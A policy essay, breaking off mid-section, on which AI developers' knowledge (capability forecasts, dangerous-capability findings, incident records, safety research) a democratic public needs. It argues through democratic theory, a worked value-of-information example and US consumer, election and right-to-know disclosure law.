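# Which Kinds of AI Developers' Knowledge Democratic Deliberation Requires

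## What a public has to decide about frontier AI, and a test for what it needs to know

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Developer knowledge is what these companies know about their models, plans and practices that outsiders cannot find out for themselves. Much of it is of no more public interest than a car maker's supplier contracts. But some of it bears on questions that voters and governments now have to settle, and people disagree about which parts the public needs.

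Five kinds of developer knowledge matter most to that dispute. Companies forecast what their systems will be able to do and when, using evidence that nobody else has. They have dangerous-capability findings, which show that a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as finding exploitable software flaws. They keep records of incidents in which a model or a safeguard went wrong. They know how much they use a model for their own work, called internal deployment, whether or not they ever release it. And they have the results of their safety research, including results that reflect badly on their products.

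### The decisions at stake

The most basic decision is whether companies may keep building more capable models, and if so how fast. If they may, somebody has to decide which tests a company must run, which safeguards it must have, and which results would oblige it to stop. A society must also decide whether to leave checking compliance to the companies or give it to a government agency, outside auditors or the courts. Whatever it decides about the companies, it has to prepare itself, for example by repairing vulnerable software or planning for lost jobs.

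These decisions are collective in that one rule covers everybody, including people who have never used a chatbot. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's bill to regulate the most powerful models, in September 2024, the outcome applied to every Californian, including those who wanted the bill. Legislatures and agencies make most of these decisions, and the voters' role is to choose, pressure and dismiss the people who make them. Any account of what the public needs to know has to fit that modest role.

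### What democratic theory asks of the people who decide

In *On Democracy*, the democratic theorist Robert Dahl (1998) imagines several hundred people who form an association and need a constitution. They consider letting the ablest and best informed members make the important decisions, but they refuse because nobody is so much wiser than the rest that his or her views should automatically prevail. They want to govern themselves as political equals, which Dahl argues requires five things: effective participation, equal votes, "enlightened understanding", control of the agenda, and the inclusion of all or most adults.

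Of Dahl's criteria, enlightened understanding bears most directly on developer knowledge. It requires that, within reasonable limits of time, every member have equal and effective opportunities to learn about "the relevant alternative policies and their likely consequences". Dahl argues that members are equally qualified to decide only if they have had an adequate chance to inquire, discuss and deliberate, so the case for letting them decide depends on their having that chance.

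Dahl requires that citizens have equal opportunities to learn what a policy would lead to, so a democracy can meet this requirement even if some citizens choose not to learn. An AI company's executives and the officials they choose to brief are citizens too. If only they get that opportunity, they have an advantage over their fellow citizens similar to an extra vote. Secrecy can therefore be a democratic fault even when the resulting decision is good.

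Dahl also separates value judgments from empirical ones, and notes that nearly every claim about policy contains both. Someone who favours universal health insurance believes that health is a good end, that government should pursue it, and that universal insurance is the best means. Similarly, someone who wants AI companies to get a licence before training a larger model believes that safety is a good end, that government should pursue it, and that licensing is the best means. Developer knowledge bears mostly on the last belief, which depends on whether licences would work and what drawbacks they would have, and bears little on whether safety is worth having.

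A sceptic will say that this asks too much of people with jobs and children. The political scientists Lupia and McCubbins offer a less demanding standard in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998). They define a reasoned choice as the one a citizen would make if she had a certain, perhaps greater, level of knowledge, even if she does not have it. People reach such choices by shortcuts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of democratic participation lists the usual ones: the press, unions, interest groups, parties, opinion leaders, and conversations with friends and family.

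Shortcuts are a good answer to the worry about overburdened voters, but a poor argument for secrecy. A shortcut works because the voter relies on someone who has the knowledge and whom she has some reason to trust. She can follow her union on pensions because the union employs people who have read the pension bill. If the only people who know how a model behaved in testing work for the company that built it, then her union, her newspaper and her party know no more about it than she does. So even though shortcuts reduce how much each citizen has to learn, developers still have to disclose just as much.

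### Could citizens leave the facts to experts?

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has proposed a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and experts find the means. This might seem to make most developer knowledge unnecessary for the public. In *Democracy, Public Equality and Modern State* (2015), Christiano explains that he wanted a role for citizens that kept them "in the driver's seat" and still left them time for work and family. The division is between aims and means because people disagree so deeply about basic values that no publicly acceptable standard could certify anyone as a moral expert, whereas expertise about means is familiar. Under this division, a public might say how much risk it will accept for how much medical progress, and leave test results and incident logs to a regulator.

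The political philosopher Jason Brennan thinks aims and means cannot be cleanly separated. His *Values-Only Voting* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017) compares Christiano's citizens to the owner of a yacht, who names the destination and lets the captain sail. The owner can at least tell Bermuda from Haiti on arrival, but voters often cannot tell how well a government has pursued their aims. Suppose they elect a Full Employment Party and unemployment doubles. The party may have failed, or it may have done the best that anyone could in terrible conditions. Telling which takes a great deal of social science. Brennan adds that choosing aims already requires facts, since nobody can sensibly rank the environment against growth without some idea of how much of one must be given up to gain more of the other.

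That last point is hard to reject, and Christiano's own scheme partly supports it, because it requires citizens to settle the trade-offs when their aims conflict. Whether avoiding a catastrophe is worth delaying medical research depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how long the delay would be. These are empirical questions, and AI companies hold much of the evidence.

Christiano has since made a concession on the yacht problem too, to a different critic. Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, objected that he had asked only whether experts serve citizens' aims, and had given citizens no reason to believe that they do. Christiano now accepts that citizens need reasonable grounds for confidence and a way to respond when those grounds fail. He thinks they can have both with little effort. Four mechanisms are supposed to keep experts faithful: solidarity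 between experts and the citizens who share their outlook, overlapping understanding among people in related specialisms, competition between rival experts, and sanctions for those who fail. When the science behind a party's policy is unsound, other scientists have an incentive to point it out, and citizens can learn of the problem without having to follow the science.

Overlapping understanding requires outsiders who can see at least part of the evidence, competition requires rival experts who can examine the same results, and sanctions require someone who can detect the failure. None of these conditions is met when a frontier AI company keeps the evidence to itself and employs the experts who understand it. Christiano's division of labour may well spare ordinary voters from reading a technical report, but it presupposes that people outside the company can read it.

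Brennan concludes, more pessimistically, that voters lack the competence to judge either aims or means, and that if they were good at sorting through expert evaluations, there would be little need for Christiano's scheme. He may be right, but incompetence is a different problem from being excluded from what developers know. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning who doesn't work at the company is excluded too, and civic education can't change that.

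### Kokotajlo and Ball's argument

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI, and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued chiefly that AI companies' secrecy excludes the public from deliberation about AI. The two still disagreed about SB 1047. They observed that the companies had each said AI policy should come from a deliberative, democratic process, yet the most advanced research now happened inside those companies, which rarely published it. Deliberation, they argued, is "simply impossible" if the public and even many specialists do not know what the companies are building, since people then do not know what they are choosing to regulate or leave alone.

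A misinformed public could pass clueless laws that do harm, or fail to act when it should. Someone who fears overregulation and someone who fears catastrophe can therefore both want disclosure, which is presumably why the two authors wrote together. They also worry about power. If only a few companies, and perhaps the top levels of the American government, knew that a system with world-changing abilities existed, that imbalance would be incompatible with republican government.

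Americans argued about SB 1047 for months, and much of the argument was recognisably deliberation, so it is too strong to call deliberation "simply impossible" without developers' knowledge. The danger of ignorance is that people can reason carefully about the wrong models, the ones they have used, when the rule they are debating will govern models they have never heard of.

The larger difficulty is that the argument does not identify which knowledge the public needs, because "what is being built" covers almost everything a company knows. Kokotajlo and Ball narrow it with four proposals: announcing major new capabilities when a company first observes them, publishing the goals and principles on which it trains its models, publishing safety cases (a company's reasons for thinking that a model will not cause catastrophe), and protecting whistleblowers. A company would disclose that it has reached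 a capability, but not how. That is sensible, but a list of measures does not provide a criterion for including these and excluding others. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported that experts who want more transparency still disagree about what it should consist of, and one reader commented on the article that "we need transparency" was becoming a mantra.

### Two tests

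A test for selecting items of developer knowledge can start from the kind of decision the information is meant to inform. Under the democratic-relevance test, an item counts if it could change, or help people contest, a collective decision about how AI is governed. Under the consumer test, an item counts if it could change whether a person buys or uses a product, or how they use it. The tests differ in who is deciding and what they are deciding, but both resemble what lawyers call materiality, the idea that information matters if it is likely to affect the decision of the person it is owed to.

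People who write about AI transparency often conflate what consumers need to know with what citizens need to know. *Democracy in the Dark* (Kwon, 2025) argues that citizens need enough information to understand and shape the forces that govern their lives, and then recommends "nutrition labels" for AI. A nutrition label helps a shopper choose between two cereals, but it has no information about whether the factory is safe. Kwon's proposed label would cover dangerous capabilities as well as intended uses. Still, the comparison suggests that the label's reader is a consumer, and disclosures designed for consumers would leave out much of what citizens need to know.

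Kokotajlo and Ball's case for publishing training goals contains the same mixture, and a document stating those goals passes both tests for different reasons. It lets users tell whether a model's odd behaviour is intended, which is a consumer's reason, or close to one. It also lets people know which principles govern systems that will be used throughout the economy and the government, and Kokotajlo and Ball defend knowing this as a basic democratic right.

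They also suggest that a government institute could announce new capabilities without naming the company. This would be nearly useless to a shopper, who cannot avoid a product without knowing who makes it, but a legislature could act on it immediately.

Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, supplies a principle behind the contrast in *Infotopia* (Fung, 2013), which distinguishes three kinds of risk that large organisations impose on people. Their products and services can injure those who use them. They can dominate people by shaping the rules under which they live. Their ordinary business can also harm third parties, as when gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in 1984, or when the losses of a few banks spread to everyone with a pension or a mortgage. Better product labels would not have protected the people of Bhopal, who were harmed because they lived near the plant.

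Fung's rule is that the public should get information about an organisation in proportion to the threat the organisation poses to citizens' vital interests. Most people would rank frontier AI companies high on that measure. But the rule is more useful for identifying organisations than for deciding which information about them the public needs. Fung concedes that people will rank threats differently according to their values and ideology, and leaves the ranking for another occasion.

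The democratic-relevance test has its own weakness. It lets in too much, because almost anything could change somebody's vote, even a chief executive's hobbies. The test needs some measure of how much an item matters.

### The value of information

Decision theorists have one. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the decider learns something before choosing. Put as a subtraction, it is the expected value of the best act after learning, minus the expected value of the best act now. For someone who would learn the whole truth, the formula is:

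Value of perfect information = E[ max over a of U(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ U(a, θ) ]

Here *a* stands for the available acts, θ for the unknown state of the world, U for how good an act's result is in that state, and E for the probability-weighted average over all states. In the left half the decider learns the state and then picks the best act for it, while in the right half she has to pick one act for all states before learning which is true.

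Health planners use the formula to decide which research to pay for, and conservationists use it to decide when to stop monitoring a species and start protecting it. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research in health impact modelling* states the central idea that "information only has value if it *changes the decision*." Its example is a policy worth adopting if it prevents more than 500 strokes. A study that lowers the estimate from 900 to 700 may be excellent science, but it wouldn't change the planners' decision, because both estimates are above 500.

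In an AI example with invented numbers, a company has an unreleased model that has a 10% chance of being unsafe. An unsafe model would do 50 units of harm to the public, where the units are arbitrary. The public can require an audit, which imposes a burden of 2 units and prevents 80% of the harm.

| | Model is safe (90%) | Model is unsafe (10%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 50 | 5 |
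| Audit | 2 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 3 |
| Audit only if unsafe | 0 | 12 | 1.2 |

Without further information, the public should order the audit, since the expected cost is 3 with an audit and 5 without one. If the company disclosed whether the model was safe, the public could order an audit only when it needed one, at an expected cost of 1.2. Disclosure is therefore worth 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 to the public. A public that audits every model already averts as much harm as it can, so the gain comes from no longer wasting 2 on auditing each safe model, and nine in ten models are safe. The company's critics and its shareholders ought to agree that disclosure is worthwhile in this case.

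Suppose a customer is deciding whether to renew her subscription. If the model is unsafe, she will suffer her share of the harm whether or not she subscribes. The subscription itself is worth the same to her if the model is safe or unsafe. Learning the truth therefore cannot change which choice is better for her, so its value to her as a customer is 0. This would not hold if the flaw deleted its users' files. The information might also lead her to cancel in protest, but since cancelling would not make her safer, she would be using her subscription to act as a citizen.

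Disclosure is most valuable when the public is close to undecided about ordering an audit. In this example, an audit is worth ordering whenever the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds 5%, and disclosure is worth about 1.9 near that threshold. If the chance were 1%, disclosure would be worth 0.38, because the public would skip the audit and would nearly always be right. At 90%, it would be worth 0.2, because the public would order the audit and would again nearly always be right.

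Real disclosures are also imperfect. Suppose the company can offer only a test result, and the test correctly flags 80% of unsafe models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The public would then audit the flagged models and allow the others without an audit, at an expected cost of 2.14. The disclosure is worth 0.86, a little under half the value of perfect information. The value of perfect information is an upper limit, and what companies actually know will usually be worth much less.

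### What the formula leaves out

The formula takes a list of possible acts as given, but somebody has to write that list, and Dahl saw the danger in this. In his story, a faction of large property holders offers the association free discussion and equal votes, on condition that members consider only proposals that the faction's own committee has put on the agenda. Developers' knowledge can give them the same sort of control. Suppose nobody outside the company has thought that the model might need an audit. The public then does nothing, at a cost of 5, instead of choosing the audit at a cost of 3. Merely announcing a 10% chance of trouble would be worth 2, even though it would leave the public exactly as unsure about the model as the company is. Full disclosure would be worth 3.8, more than double the figure in the table.

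The formula also handles accountability poorly. A report that a company broke its safety commitments last year may not change how the legislature's current options rank, in which case the formula gives it a value of zero. People still have good reason to want the report, since they may wish to criticise the company, sue it, or remember the episode when it next makes a promise. The prospect of exposure can also change conduct beforehand. If a company that expected publicity took more care, and the chance of an unsafe model fell from 10% to 6%, the expected cost of auditing everything would fall from 3 to 2.6 before any voter had learned anything. (Exposure could also have the opposite effect, if companies stopped looking for problems they would have to publish.) Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained to Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and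 grade the homework". That complaint is about accountability, and it would apply even if the companies assessed themselves correctly. This is why the democratic-relevance test includes information that helps people contest a decision.

The figure of 50 for the harm is an estimate, and citizens may reasonably disagree with it. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* argues that the uncertainties that matter most are defined by the utility of the actions they bear on, and citizens do not share a utility function. Somebody who puts the harm at 10 would skip the audit unless she knew the model was unsafe, and disclosure is worth 0.6 to her. Somebody who puts it at 2 would never order the audit, so disclosure is worth nothing to him. A society cannot look up the right figure before it deliberates, because arguing about the figure is a large part of what deliberation is for. One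 agency's estimate of the harm should therefore not determine what everyone else may know, since information that would change no decision under one reasonable set of values may be decisive under another.

The last omission threatens the contrast between citizens and customers. Downs's *Economic Theory of Political Action* argues that political information is worth almost nothing to an individual voter, because a single vote almost never decides an election. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a widely accepted estimate of 1 in 100 million for the odds that one vote decides an American presidential election. If each unit in the example stands for $1,000 per voter, disclosure is worth $1,800 to every voter when the electorate acts on it. But to one voter who is deciding whether to read the disclosure, and who cares only about her own share, it is worth $1,800 divided by 100 million,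 or less than two thousandths of a cent, so she is hardly better placed than the subscriber.

A voter who cares about other people has more reason to read. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a tiny chance of making a difference can be worth taking if the difference reaches everyone. If 200 million voters each stand to gain $1,800, the expected value of a well-informed vote is $3,600. But a disclosure policy should not depend on most voters reasoning this way.

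Downs described the problem as one of collective action. It is rational for the electorate as a whole to inform itself, but irrational for any one member to put in the time and effort. A government cannot sensibly force its citizens to be well informed, but it can force a company to publish, which makes the information easier to get for people who have a reason to look, such as reporters, campaigners, opposition parties and rival scientists. What they find reaches other voters as what Downs called "free" information, the kind that people pick up from the car radio or a newspaper at the barber's. Without publication, the people with most reason to be informed are those who lobby, and Downs expected them to have more than their share of influence for that reason.

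So the decider in the democratic-relevance test has to be the electorate as a whole, which acts through its representatives and gets its information mostly second hand. The 1.8 in the example is a gain to the whole electorate, so an item can pass the test even if hardly any voter would find it worth an evening to read.

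## What consumer law and voter law each treat as relevant information

American judges and regulators have spent decades deciding what sellers must tell customers and what political groups must tell voters. Hardly any of that law concerns AI, but it shows that what must be disclosed depends heavily on who receives the information. For example, neighbours have had a legal right to facts about how a company operates, while shoppers' interest in such facts has been treated as idle curiosity.

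### What sellers must tell buyers

The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive selling in the United States. Under its policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive only if it meets three conditions (FTC, 1983). The seller must say, omit or do something that is likely to mislead. The consumer must be acting reasonably, so a bakery may sell Danish pastry that was not made in Denmark. The misleading matter must also be material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or her conduct regarding it. The FTC (2016) repeated the test in almost the same words.

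The Commission presumes that certain claims are material, including express claims and claims about health, safety, cost, or whether the product does what it is for. For other claims, it may ask for evidence of materiality, such as a survey or a higher price for products with the advertised feature than for those without it. The consumer conduct that counts includes using a product as well as buying it. The Commission once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which could mislead only people who already owned the car.

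The FTC treats consumer injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept". A consumer is injured if she would have chosen differently without the deception, regardless of whether anyone else would have been better off if she had known.

A footnote adds two points that are important for AI. The Commission takes consumers' preferences as given, so it need not decide whether a preference is objectively justified. And an objective difference between two products is not material if it is unlikely to affect what people choose.

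The rule also leaves companies free to stay silent about many things. An omission is deceptive only if it leaves the buyer with a false impression, however useful the missing facts would have been to her. The Commission once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that shoppers thought Alaska Natives had made them. Similarly, an AI company that makes no claims about its safety research may not be misleading customers when it withholds the results.

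Product-liability law fills part of this gap with a duty to warn. A manufacturer must warn of foreseeable dangers that users would not otherwise recognise, and someone injured for lack of a warning can sue. The warning goes to whoever can act on it. For a prescription drug that is usually the doctor, so the manufacturer can ordinarily meet its duty with a technical document that most patients would struggle to follow. The maker of a lawnmower warns the user that the blade throws stones, which also protects the neighbour, though he receives no warning himself.

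The legal scholar Douglas Kysar (2004) summarizes American product disclosure rules in *Preferences for Processes*. With few exceptions, most prominently country-of-origin labels, manufacturers have to disclose only hazards and other attributes that are present in the finished product and could harm or mislead the purchaser directly. They do not have to disclose what making the product did to workers, animals or rivers.

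### Vermont's blue dots

In 1993 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rBST, a synthetic growth hormone that makes cows give more milk. It found no significant difference between milk from treated and untreated cows, and declined to require a label. A 1994 Vermont statute nonetheless required dairy manufacturers to identify products that came, or might have come, from treated cows. They could do this with a blue dot on the package, which a sign in the shop explained. The sign also gave the FDA's finding and Vermont's reason for the labels, which was "to help consumers make informed shopping decisions".

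Six trade associations sued. A district judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, but two of the three appeals judges disagreed. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy*, Judge Altimari (1996) wrote for the majority that the law probably violated the First Amendment, which protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak.

Altimari assumed, in Vermont's favour, that the labels were purely commercial speech, which American states can regulate more easily than political speech. Even so, the state needed a substantial interest. Vermont relied on "strong consumer interest" and the public's "right to know", and did not claim that health or safety concerns had prompted the law. Altimari considered this consumer curiosity, which could not alone justify forcing a company to make even an accurate factual statement. If it could, he thought, there would be no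 limit to the information states could require, such as which grains a herd ate, which medicines it received, and how old the cattle were at slaughter. In his view, shoppers who wanted such information should use "the power of their purses" and buy from producers who volunteered it.

Kysar reports that the FDA's guidelines cast doubt on labels that described milk as free of the hormone rBST, and that Monsanto, which made the hormone, aggressively challenged producers who used such labels.

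Judge Leval, dissenting in *Amestoy*, accused the majority of ignoring the record. Vermont's agriculture department had reported that people were worried about human health, the health of cows, gene technology, and the economics of dairy farming. The hormone's warning label listed udder infections, digestive disorders, and reproductive disorders in cows. A federal economist had written that if rBST pushed milk prices down, some small farmers might go out of business. Leval also argued that the FDA's finding did not settle the health question, citing a government study of 198 drugs the FDA had approved between 1976 and 1985, of which 102 had serious risks that emerged only after approval. He thought the producers really wanted to conceal the use of the hormone.

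The majority answered that Vermont could have invoked these interests but hadn't. In court, the state took no position on whether rBST was good or bad. Kysar has little sympathy for the result, but he agrees that Leval was trying to resolve a different case from the one in front of him.

Leval gave the better account of Vermonters' concerns, but a milk label could address only some of them. A shopper worried about her own health can use a blue dot to choose her milk. If she is worried about small farms, she can refuse to buy the milk, but that will not keep a farm in business while everyone else buys the cheaper carton. A legislature could restrict the hormone or support the farmers. The dispute was largely about what kind of dairy industry Vermont should have, and the state responded with a label for shoppers. The court then judged the law as a way to help shoppers and found that they had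 no strong claim to the information.

Vermont did better when it named a public purpose. In 2001 the same appeals court upheld the state's labels for products containing mercury, which were meant to help people dispose of the products properly. Kysar explains that the court distinguished *Amestoy* because Vermont was now protecting health and the environment from mercury poisoning. Vermont's legislature also stated its reasons when it later required labels on genetically engineered food. It found that the FDA does not independently test the safety of these foods, and that manufacturers finance or run most of the tests. *District court largely upholds mandatory GE disclosures* (2015) describes how most of that law survived its first challenge.

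The judges in *Amestoy* were deciding when a state may compel a company to speak, which is a narrower question than what is worth knowing. They also relied on everyone's agreement that the two kinds of milk were indistinguishable, but in 2010 another federal appeals court, reviewing Ohio's milk labels, found that they differed.

### Buyers who care how a thing is made

Kysar objects to *Amestoy*'s distinction between information about a product and information about the process that produced it. The same distinction had appeared in trade law. In 1991 an international panel ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna, imposed because Mexico's fishing fleet killed too many dolphins. The panel reasoned that the method of fishing could not affect tuna as a product.

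He offers three accounts of why buyers might still care about processes. They may hope to change a practice by rewarding companies that avoid it. They may get less satisfaction from a product made in a way they object to, much as a stolen slice of apple pie is a different dessert from one received as a gift. Or they may regard buying as a moral act, whatever its effects. Only the first account depends on buyers being right about the effects of their purchases, so boycotters were not necessarily confused if their boycott achieved nothing.

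Defenders of the distinction reasonably worry that consumers misunderstand complicated production methods, and that activists or protectionist industries exploit the misunderstanding. In one survey that Kysar cites, only 44% of Americans rejected the false statement that genetically modified tomatoes contain genes but ordinary tomatoes do not. But people also misunderstand the products themselves, and few would conclude that food companies should stop listing ingredients.

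Kysar's argument applies fairly easily to AI. A customer might cancel her subscription on learning that a company had trained its model on pirated books or broken a promise about safety testing, even if the model answers her questions as well as ever. Under the FTC's footnote, a false claim about either matter would be material if enough customers cared, so the consumer test must cover more than the product itself.

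### Voters who wanted a donor list

The leading case on what voters may demand to know began when six people who disliked the politics of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC) filed a complaint against it with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Federal law requires any "political committee" to register and to disclose its spending and the names of donors who give more than $200 a year. A group can qualify by spending more than $1,000 in a year to influence federal elections, and the six said AIPAC had done so. The FEC's lawyer thought it probably had, but the agency dismissed the complaint because AIPAC's major purpose was lobbying on issues, not electing candidates.

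In *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether the six could challenge that dismissal. American courts hear cases only from people who have suffered an actual injury, and it was not obvious that the six had, since they had bought nothing and lost no money. By six votes to three, the justices held that lacking the information was injury enough, because the information would help the six, and others they shared it with, to evaluate candidates and judge the role of AIPAC's money in an election.

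The FEC's best argument was that every other voter lacked the same information. Courts often turn away grievances that the whole public shares, on the theory that the public can take them to its elected representatives. Justice Breyer replied for the majority that courts do this when the harm is also abstract, as with a general wish to see the law obeyed. He reasoned that a concrete harm is still concrete when millions of people suffer it, as in a mass accident, and described the voters' lack of information as "directly related to voting, the most basic of political rights".

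Under the FTC's test, a deceived consumer has a claim because she would probably have chosen differently. For the six voters, it was enough that a donor list would help them judge candidates and that they might tell other people about it, which is how most political information reaches voters. They did not have to show that the list would have changed any vote, including their own.

*Akins* gives advocates of AI disclosure only limited support. The voters won the right to sue but did not get the donor list, and the justices sent the case back without deciding whether AIPAC had to register. More importantly, the voters' right came from a statute. In 1974 the Supreme Court had turned away a taxpayer who relied on the Constitution to seek details of the Central Intelligence Agency's spending. Justice Scalia, in *Federal Election Comm'n v. Akins*, thought the two cases indistinguishable. He also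 warned that if Congress regularly authorised such suits, power would shift from the executive to the courts. So American voters have no general right to information that would help them vote, only a right to what legislatures have decided they should have. Legislatures still need some way of deciding what that is.

### The neighbours of a chemical plant

Congress made one such decision in 1986, when it created the Toxics Release Inventory through the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The act came after the Bhopal disaster of 1984 and a leak the following summer from another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, which sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Facilities in the listed industries with at least ten full-time employees must report every year on each listed chemical they handle in large quantities, usually more than 25,000 pounds if they make or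 process it. They report how many pounds went into the air, water and land, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures for each plant.

Anyone can see the emissions figures without buying anything. They are of little use to a shopper choosing between brands, because they are sorted by plant and chemical. A bottle of detergent may contain ingredients from four plants, any of which may supply forty brands. But a family living downwind, or a town council considering a permit, needs the figures sorted this way. The figures are also purely process information, because a chemical released through the chimney is not in the product. A rule that covered only the product would leave it out.

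The inventory has well-known faults. Companies may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another. Reported releases fell by nearly half over roughly the first decade, but it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to publicity, other regulation, or changes in the estimates. The law does handle trade secrecy well. A company that can justify a claim of secrecy may withhold a chemical's exact identity from competitors, but it must still tell neighbours the general class of chemical and how much it released.

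### Other readers, including investors

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, apply the same thinking to AI companies. Both have worked on corporate sustainability reporting for decades, and both have ties to the Partnership on AI, whose draft disclosure recommendations the article discusses. They argue that whether information is material depends on the decision the reader has to make. Governments need to know a technology's effects on society and the economy to make policy, civil society organisations need to know its effects on people to campaign, and researchers need information for their work on safety and security.

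Their example is scores on benchmarks, the standard tests companies use to compare models. They think these scores may be useful to researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. That is surely right for most benchmarks, but a policymaker would have every reason to care about a test of whether a model can break into computer networks. Their examples of audiences also leave out voters, who presumably have to rely on governments and campaigners to read the reports for them.

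Disclosure law is most developed for investors. Under American securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell shares, or how to vote them. This test covers harms to the public only when they affect the company. Allison-Hope and Wallace point to the backlash against data centres, which became a problem for investors once it threatened the business. Limited liability also caps the investor's financial interest. Someone with $1,000 of shares can lose no more than $1,000, whether an accident costs the public exactly what the company is worth or fifty times as much. The timing of disclosure can also depend on the recipient. In June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a share offering to the Securities and Exchange Commission,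 whose staff could read it when investors could not.

### What if shoppers care about everything that citizens do?

Together, the FTC's footnote and Kysar's argument cast doubt on the contrast between the consumer test and the democratic-relevance test, and so on the need for a separate test for citizens. If regulators take preferences as given, and buyers may care about anything a company does, then a customer can boycott an AI company over a broken promise, a hushed-up accident, or a plan to automate her brother's job. Each of these would interest a voter and could lose the company a sale. Kysar thinks people increasingly shop this way. He cites the political scientist Deborah Guber, who found that environmental causes had succeeded in the marketplace during a decade when they failed at the ballot box.

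Once ethical purchasing counts, the consumer and democratic tests will select many of the same topics, and a defense of the democratic test that assumes customers are selfish misrepresents them. The tests still differ, first over people who are not customers.

A retired bus driver who has never used a chatbot has no subscription to cancel, but AI may still affect his pension, his hospital's computers and the software that runs his water supply. The consumer test accepts a wide range of customer motives, but it helps him only if paying customers happen to share his concerns, and they may not. Under the second half of the FTC's footnote, a difference that customers do not care about is immaterial, no matter how large it is. Suppose a model's customers like it because it is very good at finding flaws in software, and do not much mind who else uses it. The danger to everyone else's software would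 then be immaterial to the sale. That rule may be sensible for policing advertisements, but it would be a strange way to decide what the public may know.

Some harms also affect people regardless of what they buy. The subscriber in the audit example could not make herself safer by cancelling, though she might still want to cancel for ethical reasons, to avoid taking part in the business. For that decision, she needs to know which company misbehaved, while a legislature needs to know how common the problem is, what causes it, and whether a proposed rule would prevent it at a tolerable cost. If every frontier developer had the same weakness in its safeguards, a boycotter could only respond by giving up AI. The finding might be very important to a legislature, because it would suggest that competition will not fix the problem.

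Consumers cannot buy a model that a company keeps for its own use or supplies only to a single government agency, so there is no package to label. A defender of the consumer test can reply that customers who find out about the model can punish the company by cancelling another product. But if every fact about a company is relevant to every product it sells, the test no longer identifies the facts that matter to a particular purchase, and it treats subscribing as a way to vote on the company's conduct.

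Buying a subscription is a poor substitute for voting. A bank that spends $10 million a year on a company's models has over 40,000 times the weight of a student who spends $240, which is hard to reconcile with Dahl's requirement of equal votes. Kysar himself cites evidence that income strongly affects people's willingness to pay for organic and fairly traded goods. He also accepts that buyers can only react to the options on offer and have no part in deliberating about new ones, and he concludes that ethical consumption can supplement regulation but cannot replace it. Customers cannot, for example, use their purchases to make audits mandatory for every developer.

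Kysar also argues that people's preferences depend partly on what others have already told them, so a regulator cannot work out what to disclose by watching which facts buyers respond to now. Few shoppers asked about dolphins before campaigners told them how the tuna fleet fished. What voters want to know about AI likewise depends partly on what they have already heard. Both tests therefore have to cover information that could change a decision if people knew it, and a poll showing that nobody has asked about a subject is weak evidence that it fails either test.

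### What customers need and electorates mostly do not

Some information also matters to consumers but rarely to voters. Suppose a clinic is choosing between two AI tools that write up consultations, and one gets a drug or dose wrong in 2% of notes and the other in 5%. At 10,000 notes a year, that is 200 errors against 500. The clinic needs these error rates more than almost anything else the sellers could tell it, and it needs them for its own specialty and patients' accents, because an average over all uses could easily hide the difference. The rates would plainly be material under the FTC's categories, but they would rarely change anyone's view of how to govern frontier AI. The same is true of prices, outages, how long a company keeps a customer's files, and when it will withdraw an old version of a model.

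Voters might reasonably want a rule that sellers of medical software measure such errors and report them to buyers. To decide on that rule, they need to know roughly how often these tools go wrong and whether clinics can already find this out, but not the figure for each product. But when the state is the customer, as when a benefits agency uses a model to screen claims, voters do need to know that model's error rate, because the claimants did not choose the software and cannot take their claims to another agency.

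## Company forecasts of what AI will do and when

A frontier AI company has to guess what its future models will be able to do, because it commits money to chips and electricity well before it trains the models that will use them. Researchers usually start with small training runs. They fit a curve to the results, called a scaling law, that relates computing power and data to performance, and extend it to larger runs they have not yet done. They then use the company's computing plans to estimate how far along the curve it will be in a given year. The last step is the hardest: deciding what level of performance would amount to a capability that matters, such as running a research project unaided, and estimating when a model will reach it.

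Outsiders can make cruder forecasts. The evaluation group METR measures software tasks by how long they would take a person. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reported that the length of task that models can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would take about two and a half years to get from a model that can do a day's work (eight hours) to one that can do a month's, and a little over four and a half years to get to one that can do a year's. The trend doesn't show which of these would count as an automated researcher. If AI began to speed up AI research and the doubling time fell to four months, a model that can do a year's work would arrive two years sooner.

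Companies can tell whether that is happening much better than outsiders can, because they know how their unreleased models perform and how they plan to divide their computing power. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The Institute for Progress notes that people outside the companies still have a poor understanding of how scaling up this training affects what models can do.

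### Forecasts, goals and remarks

A company's forecast is what it thinks will happen, which can differ from its goal because a company may reasonably set a goal that it expects to miss. An executive's remark can express either, and listeners often cannot tell which.

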